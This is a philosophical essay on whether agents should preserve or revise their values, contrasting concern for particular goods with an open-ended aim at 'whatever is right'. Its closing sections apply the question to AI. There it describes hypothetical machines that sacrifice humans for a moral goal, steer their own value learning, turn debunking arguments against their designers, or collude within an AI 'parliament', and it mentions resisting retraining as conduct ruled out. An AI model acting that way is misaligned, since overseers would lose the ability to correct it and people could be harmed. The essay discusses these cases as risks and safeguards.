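Bostrom acknowledged that agents might change their goals if they have preferences about what their goals are. One framework for thinking about ethics describes such preferences in terms of *life goals*. A life goal is something a person pursues for its own sake in every part of her life, while looking for better ways to achieve it and trying to keep it from changing. A doctor who works hard to save lives in the hospital but never thinks about saving them elsewhere has only a life plan.

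Some life goals are *directly specified*, such as reducing inequality. If Ana had this goal and replaced it with another, the change would be a failure of goal preservation, judged by the old goal, even if she was pleased afterwards. Other goals are *indirectly specified*, which means they give a method for working out what to pursue. For example, Ana might aim to act on whatever she would conclude after long thought in good conditions. She could then give up any particular conclusion without giving up the goal, but she would still be committed to the method.

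The method might not lead to a single answer. If small differences in Ana's starting point led her to different conclusions, she would be partly choosing her values, not just discovering them. Aboodi also calls this kind of indirectly specified goal a procedural motive, and it counts as *de dicto*, so adopting it would make Ana much more like Ben.

The definition of a life goal may also make devoted people sound more rigid than they are. Someone with a cause might not mind if she fell in love, had long, honest conversations with her partner, and ended up living for something else. Perhaps her goal has exceptions. That seems a less clumsy way to describe someone who is relaxed about certain changes than saying she must have a further goal of being a person who reflects. A utilitarian, for example, might allow himself to care partly about something other than the general welfare if he ever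 falls in love. But each exception makes him more likely to abandon the rest of the goal, and a resolution to pursue equality until one no longer feels like it hardly counts as a final goal.

Someone who cares only about particular things can have preferences like these, because having them doesn't require thinking about what is right. It is harder to say which changes these preferences should allow. L. A. Paul, who has written about experiences that transform people in ways they cannot foresee, suggests that choosing such an experience may be rational for someone who wants to have new preferences. Callard objects that this reason is too general, because it supports having a child and emigrating equally well. It would also support joining a cult.

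Richard Pettigrew developed another approach after long deliberation about whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values. His present self might prefer to stay childless while his later self prefers being a parent, and both belong to the collective. This gives him a reason to take his later values seriously before he has them. But a pill that changed his values would also produce a later self who approved of taking it, so he would still need to know which later selves deserve a say.

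#### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

Ammann then argues that whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new value is a good one. For example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable. Ammann suggests this is because Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Finley, who comes to love jazz after a recommendation algorithm supplies one video after another, is somewhere in between.

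Self-direction does not seem to be enough. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him only 1% more like a murderer. He might accept, and then be slightly more willing to accept the next offer. He chooses freely at every step and can stop whenever he likes, but he may still end up a murderer. A change also does not always have to be easy to reverse. New parents cannot go back to not being parents, but their change in values is not like Elsa's. So the ability to change course is better understood as a safeguard, which matters most when a person has little idea where a change will lead.

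Legitimacy doesn't give Ana a reason to accept a change either, unless she cares about how her values develop as well as about the gap.

### Working towards a value one cannot yet see

Daniel set out to love something he did not yet love. Callard calls this *aspiration* and contrasts it with *self-cultivation*, in which people change themselves to suit values they already have. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, Callard gave up vegetarianism because she wanted to be a good guest, and then tried to enjoy the meat. This was self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality. Bill, who has never liked classical music, is an aspirant. He takes a class, listens to a piece every night and subscribes to the symphony. He does not expect this to relax him or impress anyone, and it takes time and money from his other projects.

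It is hard to say what reason Bill has. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Bill's new value follows from his old ones, he is only working out what he already valued. If it does not, acquiring it seems to be something that happens to him rather than something he does. Callard answers that an aspirant takes guidance from the person she is trying to become. Her efforts succeed or fail by that person's standards, which she understands imperfectly at first and better as she goes on.

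The book's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) contrasts her with a classmate who only wants a good grade. She wants one too, but she would refuse any shortcut that did not help her appreciate music. She cannot yet say, to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. According to Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), people like her act on a *proleptic*, or anticipatory, reason, which has two sides. One side, such as the grade, appeals to the student as she is now, and the other is something she will fully understand only once she loves music.

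Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. As running became easier, he noticed other pleasures in it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though these reasons changed as he changed. The student also has ordinary reasons, since music seems valuable to her and people she respects love it.

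Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, questions whether Callard's student is interested in music at all. The student believes music is valuable but takes little pleasure in it, and she reproaches herself for this. Wolfson thinks stamp collecting or snail racing might do just as well for her. He suspects she has what Myles Burnyeat, writing about Aristotle, called "a generalized desire to do whatever should turn out to be noble". If so, her motive is similar to Ben's.

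Wolfson prefers to imagine a student who has already been moved by something she heard and takes the class to hear more in it. She cares about music, though she understands it only partly, so her openness comes from a *de re* concern. A student who wants to find whatever other people hear in music has a local *de dicto* desire instead. Many students presumably have both, and neither requires thinking about rightness.

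Wolfson's description is more believable, but the change it describes is less radical. His student deepens an interest she already has, so her case does not explain how someone could work towards a value that does not interest them at all. If aspiration always starts from an inkling of a value, people cannot aspire to values they have no inkling of.

An inkling can also mislead. A recruit to Elsa's cult might work hard to appreciate its doctrines, trusting that he will see the point later, and he could not easily tell from his own experience whether they had one. Callard sets this problem aside by considering only changes for the better. She also grants that aspiration is not usually the best way to satisfy a person's existing preferences. The goal-preservation argument therefore still applies to anyone who judges the future only by those preferences. It does not apply to aspirants, because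 they already give some weight to a value they only half understand.

### What Ana can welcome

Ana can welcome the discovery that what she minded all along was differences in standing, because her concern for equality survives it. She can also learn to care about new things. If she suspects that her work on the gap has made her overlook how hard life is for the poorest families, she can spend more time with them and try to care about them the way Daniel tried to like jazz.

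Ana would find it much harder to welcome the conclusion that equality has no value in itself. Ceasing to care about equality would not refine her concern for it, and coming to care about something else would give her no reason to want the old concern gone. She would also find it hard to judge the matter impartially because, as Callard points out, a person who asks whether one of her own values is worthwhile is already biased in its favor. Ana could ask whether someone with only her other values would also value equality. But a negative answer would show what that person should value, not what Ana should, since she already values equality. Even if she decided that she ought not to value equality, she would still have to stop valuing it, and Carbonell argues that deep commitments change slowly.

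The best reason Ana could have to listen is that she wants to be someone honest arguments can change. In the earlier model, reflection left her 4 points worse off. If she values being open more than those 4 points, she will listen, but she will still see the possible loss of her concern for equality as a drawback. If the stakes in the two plans were ten times as large, she would lose 40 points by reflecting and might well refuse. Ben would gain 48 points, so he would be even keener to listen than before.

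## When what is right might be repugnant, or nothing at all

Ben's eagerness to listen is easy to admire because he had only two answers to choose between, and a decent person could live with either. But his wish to do whatever is right doesn't rule out an answer that would horrify him, or guarantee that there is an answer at all.

### The stone tablet

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Moral Void*, recalls a "horrible" interview question he once suggested for people who wanted to build safe AI: would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do? Anyone who answers no has to say when they would refuse to do the right thing, and anyone who answers yes has to say how right it would have to be, and for how many babies.

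Yudkowsky then imagines that you get to read a stone tablet, somewhere in the fabric of the universe, with the true morality written on it. The inscription is "Pain Is Good". He asks what you would have hoped to find there, and suggests that you might just do that instead. If Ben's only moral motive is the wish to do right, he seems committed to hurting people, while Ana would go back to work.

Yudkowsky worries that the word "morality" can switch off ordinary decency, as he thinks the word "God" does. His evidence is a 1966 study by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin, who gave 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua's army killing everyone in Jericho. He found that 66% approved of what Joshua did and 26% totally disapproved. Another 168 children read the same story with Joshua replaced by a General Lin in ancient China, and only 7% approved.

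The study shows that an authority can greatly change a moral verdict, but it does not show how. Some of the children may have assumed that God had good reasons, and others may have sided with their own people. Neither response requires a desire to do right as such.

Two readers of *The Moral Void* saw a danger in the opposite view. One pointed out that people can ask "why should I even listen?" about any moral argument they dislike, as a slave owner could have asked an abolitionist. The other said that if the tablet praised pain, he would decide that his intuition about pain was mistaken, and that a psychopath could write his own tablet too. Both objections have force, because being open to changing one's values means little if a person can never give up something they feel sure of.

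Ben should probably conclude that the tablet is a fake rather than obey it, because he is much surer that pain is bad than that any tablet is reliable. Suppose that hurting someone is worth −10 to him if pain is bad and +10 if pain is good, and that the tablet leaves him with a credence of only 0.001 that pain is good. Hurting someone then has an expected value of −9.98. The +10 would have to be 999 times as large for him to be indifferent. His confidence that pain is bad therefore protects him against most horrifying conclusions, though not against one with large enough stakes.

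It does not help if the tablet is genuine and Ben knows it. He can then avoid hurting people only if he cares about something besides doing right. Yudkowsky admires religious believers who defy what they take to be God's will in order to rescue a slave, as Huckleberry Finn more or less does, but thinks they are mistaken about how the universe works.

### What the word "right" names

Yudkowsky thinks no tablet of this kind could be genuine. In *The Meaning of Right*, also from 2008, he writes that when he was young he thought it his duty to be ready to obey an external morality, whatever it demanded. He even questioned the value of happiness and human lives. He now thinks he knew more about morality than he realised. He argues that if he had known nothing, the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" would have seemed as plausible to him as any other. He would have rejected that rule, so he must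 already have had some standard for judging it.

On his theory, that standard is what he means by "right". It is a huge collection of questions about an outcome, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. It also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them, and nobody could write it all down.

The collection does not change when his wants change. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but killing would still be wrong. Matters of taste do depend on what he wants, so if he came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would make sense to choose the almond ice cream.

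In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) concludes that goodness is nothing more than things like happiness, truth and the lives of beings that can feel. If a tablet were inscribed with praise of pain, the inscription would therefore either be false or be about something other than what is right.

On this reading, Ben is much closer to Ana than he seemed. A person who wants a sloop wants a boat of a certain build, not some further quality of being a sloop. Similarly, if "right" names a collection of concerns, someone who wants what is right wants people to be alive, happy and free. Zhang could then hardly complain that Ben cares about something unworthy.

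The two attitudes still differ, because a person can want something under one description and not under another. Someone may want to meet the author of a favourite novel but have no interest in meeting the woman next door, even though she wrote it. Ben does not know everything that "right" covers, so he needs a general description to aim at what he hasn't yet identified. Ana aims at equality, which may matter less than she thinks.

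One objection to Yudkowsky's theory is that it has trouble explaining moral disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If each is talking about their own collection of concerns, both may be telling the truth, and they don't disagree. Yudkowsky expects human minds to be similar enough for their concerns to overlap a great deal, especially after people have heard the same arguments. He doesn't expect this of a machine that only wants to make paperclips. But his prediction about humans could be wrong, even for a single person. If Ben's concerns still conflict however long he reflects, the word "right" may not refer to anything definite when he uses it.

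Ben also faces a version of the tablet problem. The collection includes arguments he has never heard, and he cannot rule out that one of them would lead him to something he now finds repugnant. If one did, the instruction would come from his own standards rather than from the structure of the universe.

### Concern that depends on a theory

Many philosophers think moral truth does not depend on human concerns in this way. Non-naturalist realists such as Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and David Enoch believe that moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, are not part of the natural world, and cause nothing in it. Parfit added that nothing would matter if there were no such facts.

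Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, argues that it is morally wrong to accept Parfit's claim. Part of a person's moral outlook is her view of what should change her mind. Two people may treat their partners equally well, but if one of them would stop caring should his partner put on weight, he is a much worse partner. Hayward compares three things a person might say:

- If the Mets lose tonight, nothing matters. (The Mets are a New York baseball team.)
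- If God is dead, everything is permitted. (Hayward takes this from Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*.)
- If there are no non-natural moral facts, nothing matters.

Suppose Hayward's partner is in pain. Because non-natural facts cause nothing, her pain, their history and his promises would all be the same without them. If he stopped caring about her because a metaphysical theory turned out to be false, he would betray her, just as he would if he stopped caring because the Mets had lost.

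A realist might answer that moral facts exist necessarily, so we need not worry about what would follow without them. Hayward replies that attitudes to impossible cases can still be wicked, as a willingness to torture a unicorn would be. And realists could rationally change their minds about whether there are any non-natural facts, as many people have.

Another answer, drawn from a suggestion by David Lewis, is that philosophers who lost faith in non-natural facts might adopt the next best theory of morality and go on as before. Hayward accepts that many would, but he asks why anybody needed non-natural facts in the first place if another theory can explain why his partner matters.

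Melis Erdur (2016) and Matthew Bedke (2020) have made related objections. Erdur complained that realism gives the wrong ultimate explanation of why an atrocity is wrong, because it appeals to an independent moral fact instead of what happened to the victims. Bedke argued that realists would face a dilemma if they received evidence that torture lacks the non-natural property of wrongness. They would be immoral if they became less sure that torture is wrong, and irrational if they did not, because they would be ignoring evidence about the property they think makes torture wrong.

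### Enoch's reply

Enoch (2021) accepts that realists believe conditionals such as "If there are no non-natural properties, no act is wrong", but denies that they have to draw conclusions from them. Some conditionals are *junk knowledge*, meaning that a person can know them but would lose her reason to believe them if she learned that the "if" part was true.

You probably believe that a creature without a brain has no thoughts, so you should also believe that if you have no brain, you have no thoughts. But if doctors scanned your head and found it empty, you would give up the theory that thinking requires a brain rather than conclude that you had never had a thought. In the same way, a realist who became convinced that there are no non-natural facts could decide that wrongness never depended on them, and go on believing that torture is wrong.

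He replies to Erdur that "because" has two senses. A driver is guilty because she was driving at 90 miles an hour, and also because the law sets a limit of 70. These facts explain her guilt in different ways, and neither makes the other redundant. Similarly, a realist can say that an atrocity is wrong because of what it does to people, and that a moral principle explains why that makes it wrong.

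Enoch's reply succeeds against the charge that realists must be ready to abandon the people they love. Someone can reasonably be more confident that a partner's pain matters than in any theory about why it matters, and such a person should give up the theory first. But the reply does not answer Hayward's question about what the non-natural facts were for. The more confident realists are that their partners would matter without these facts, the less the facts seem to contribute. Enoch also has no general account of when a conditional is junk, so his case depends on how closely morality resembles the example of the missing brain. Bedke replies to Enoch in *Kowtowing to a Non-natural Realm* (2022) and defends a sharper version of the dilemma.

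Hayward's complaint is about a theory, not anyone's motives. A realist can love his partner directly, and Ben may have no view about non-natural facts. But if Ben's only moral motive is to do what is right, his concern for the poorest families depends on whether anything is right. Enoch's reply helps Ben as long as he still believes that helping them is right, whatever he comes to think about metaphysics. If he concluded that nothing is right or wrong, he would have no moral motive left to help them.

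In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky points out that most people would drag a child off the train tracks even without a moral justification. They could do so because they care about the child. Clara, who cares directly about the families as well as wanting to do right, would keep going to work for the same reason. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) suggests that people may not even need moral knowledge to settle what to do, and asks who should care whether realism is true. Ben should care whether it is true, unless he has some of Clara's direct concern.

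### Asking a better version of oneself

If there are no independent moral facts, "whatever is right" might mean whatever Ben would want if he knew more and thought better. Smith's analysis of rightness is of this kind, although he hopes that all rational people would end up agreeing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 essay on idealised values covers many versions of the idea, was once inclined to accept it but came to doubt that it could give people an authoritative answer.

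The idea works well for simple factual mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is an unconscious robot, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. Any sensible way of improving Alfred would correct this mistake.

In other cases, it is unclear what would count as an improvement. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and Ben learns that it would do the same to him. If a better version of Ben is one who has read everything, he should care only about himself, but if the novel is a kind of brainwashing, the better version has never read it. After reading it, Ben would say that it had opened his eyes, but this wouldn't settle the question, because a brainwashed person would say the same.

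Ben might not recognise a version of himself who knew everything, either. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. His larger self explains that this is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. His larger self says this would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether his larger self has seen something precious or lost his way.

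To decide whom to trust, he would need to know which changes improve a person and which only alter him. Carlsmith considers three ways to settle this:

- He could pick a procedure, such as learning all the facts, whatever he himself thinks of it. But on a theory that bases value on people's own attitudes, it is hard to say why he should obey a procedure he does not endorse.
- He could use the procedure that his present attitudes favour. But these may conflict or leave the question open, and they may contain the faults he hoped to correct.
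- He could use whichever procedure his improved self would favour. But he has to know which self is the improved one before he can ask.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, and cannot simply look up what some hypothetical self would think. This doesn't make all values equally good, since Alfred would still be making a mistake about Doggo. But it does create a problem for Ben, whose credences in the formal model were about a truth he could not affect. If several procedures are equally acceptable and lead to different answers, he can choose an answer by choosing a procedure, like the child who decides on a career by deciding which parent to ask.

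### Whether people would accept the answer

Even if it were clear what is right, most people might not want to do it. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and want to pursue it *de dicto*, given good conditions and help from superintelligent advisers. Readers of earlier drafts were surprisingly optimistic, and many thought that even a global dictator would work out what was truly valuable and bring it about.

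The essay's argument against this covers both views of moral truth. If moral realism is true, the correct view could be very far from what people now want, and might well seem alien to them. If internalism is also true, believing the correct view would motivate them to act on it, so they might prefer not to learn it. People may avoid lectures about giving to charity for this reason. If externalism is true, they could all learn the correct view and carry on as before.

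If realism is false, what is right may stay much closer to what each person wants, but different people will have less reason to agree. Two people who start with similar values will still be close if their values change a little, but may end up far apart if they change a lot. Even if both became utilitarians, they would have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of mind can have them. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human preferences are specific enough to settle these questions.

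Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that people would act on what they would conclude after long reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after many years of thought you would decide that your partner's interests were no more important than anyone else's. You would probably still buy the present. Your wiser self could try to explain the argument, but you might not understand it any better than a Sumerian priest would understand online privacy. They suspect that most people today would find the idea of such reflection confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard the person it produced as an unwelcome stranger.

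This is a guess about people's attitudes, not a survey result. The essay offers some indirect evidence from billionaires' giving. If billionaires earn a 5% return on their $16 trillion, they receive about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of it. This suggests abundance alone does not make people generous. It is weaker evidence about *de dicto* motivation, since someone could give away a fortune out of love for one hospital, or keep it because of a sincere but mistaken moral theory.

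Some reluctance to obey one's wiser self is also reasonable. If Carlsmith can't tell whether the giant has improved or gone astray, he is not simply being selfish when he chooses the puppies. But someone who refuses even to hear the giant's reasons will never find out which has happened.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about what a minority who want to do what is good could achieve. A multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait may get most of them, because other people care about the coins less than he does. People who want what is best could likewise trade for it with people who mainly want other things. Such bargains would not require everyone to become like Ben, but they could fail if a few people held all the power, or if someone threatened to destroy what others valued.

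### Machines that aim at what is right

Designers of AI systems face the same choice between fixed concerns and an open-ended aim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered building a machine whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. Its programmers would not have to know what that is, because the machine could work it out better than they could. It would also refuse to do something terrible even if humanity, after long reflection, wanted it to.

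Bostrom saw that a machine that wants to do whatever is right might be a disaster for people. If the right thing to do is maximise pleasure, for example, the machine might turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. If there are no moral truths of the kind its goal depends on, it would need other instructions, such as to do what humanity would want after reflection, or to shut itself down.

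Bostrom's fallback was *moral permissibility*. The machine would do what humanity would want on reflection, as long as this was not morally wrong. People could then go on living as they liked even if something else would be better. This works only if morality allows less than the best outcome. Otherwise, the machine would still have to sacrifice us.

So Bostrom imagined devoting almost the whole accessible universe to pleasure but keeping our galaxy for people. He was inclined to prefer this even if it was morally impermissible. This preference is one answer to Yudkowsky's interview question. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who holds it gives morality great weight but does not want to do what is right in every case.

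Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, combines an open-ended aim with firm restraints. Anthropic says it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them, and it doesn't try to settle what that theory is. This is close to a *de dicto* aim, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open.

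But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect, as a very strong default, values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture. If Claude's reasoning reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with these values, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. A machine that followed this advice would treat the stone tablet as a fake.

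During the present period of AI development, the constitution also gives very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. Claude may object to a task and refuse it, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining, even if it has concluded that doing so would be right. Anthropic accepts that this could lead to worse outcomes when Claude is right and its overseers are wrong. It asks for this anyway because training is imperfect, so neither Claude nor anyone else can yet be sure that Claude's moral judgement is sound.

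### Debunking arguments

A machine that wanted to do what is right would also have to decide which human moral beliefs to trust. Ben refused a pill that would make him believe in welfare whether or not that view was right. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, people have in effect already taken such a pill, because natural selection shaped their values to help them survive and reproduce, not to track moral truth.

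In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine what these arguments mean for AI. They describe a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that someone gave her a pill to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

If an argument of this sort discredits all our values, we cannot avoid the problem by giving a machine a goal such as "act on the true moral theory", because the same argument discredits the value judgement behind that decision. Dale and Saad think that sweeping arguments are the least plausible, and that narrower ones deserve more attention. For example, the tendency to favour one's own group may explain why people give so little weight to the suffering of animals.

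A machine could learn the wrong lesson even from a good argument. If it rejected people's bias against animals because that bias came from group loyalty, it might also reject their special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Or it might look for debunking arguments against whichever of its values were hardest to satisfy, and so steer its own learning. It could also use such arguments against its designers, since it would know that they had shaped its values and that evolution had shaped theirs.

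Keeping debunking arguments from the machine would probably not work, because a capable system would find or reinvent them. Dale and Saad therefore want machines that can respond to these arguments but err on the side of changing too little, and whose mistakes people can correct. They favor this caution because a mistaken response could make almost any powerful machine dangerous, while a correct one would not make an otherwise dangerous machine safe.

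One proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a simple version, three copies of a language model play a utilitarian, an opponent of utilitarianism who believes in strict duties, and a defender of common sense. The experimenters show them invented evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. They do not know that the person does not exist. If the rule requires unanimity, one vote against prevents the killing.

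How well the safeguard works depends on how much the members differ. Three copies of one model might all accept the same bad argument, so Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design and training as well as their instructions. They also warn that members who debate could collude or fall into groupthink.

A parliament like this would usually do nothing when its members disagreed, which is sensible if the greatest danger is a sudden and irreversible mistake. But if the debunking argument about animals is sound, doing nothing would let great harm continue, since factory farms kill tens of billions of land animals a year. A single member defending common sense could block any change, just as easily as it could save the imaginary person from the vote.
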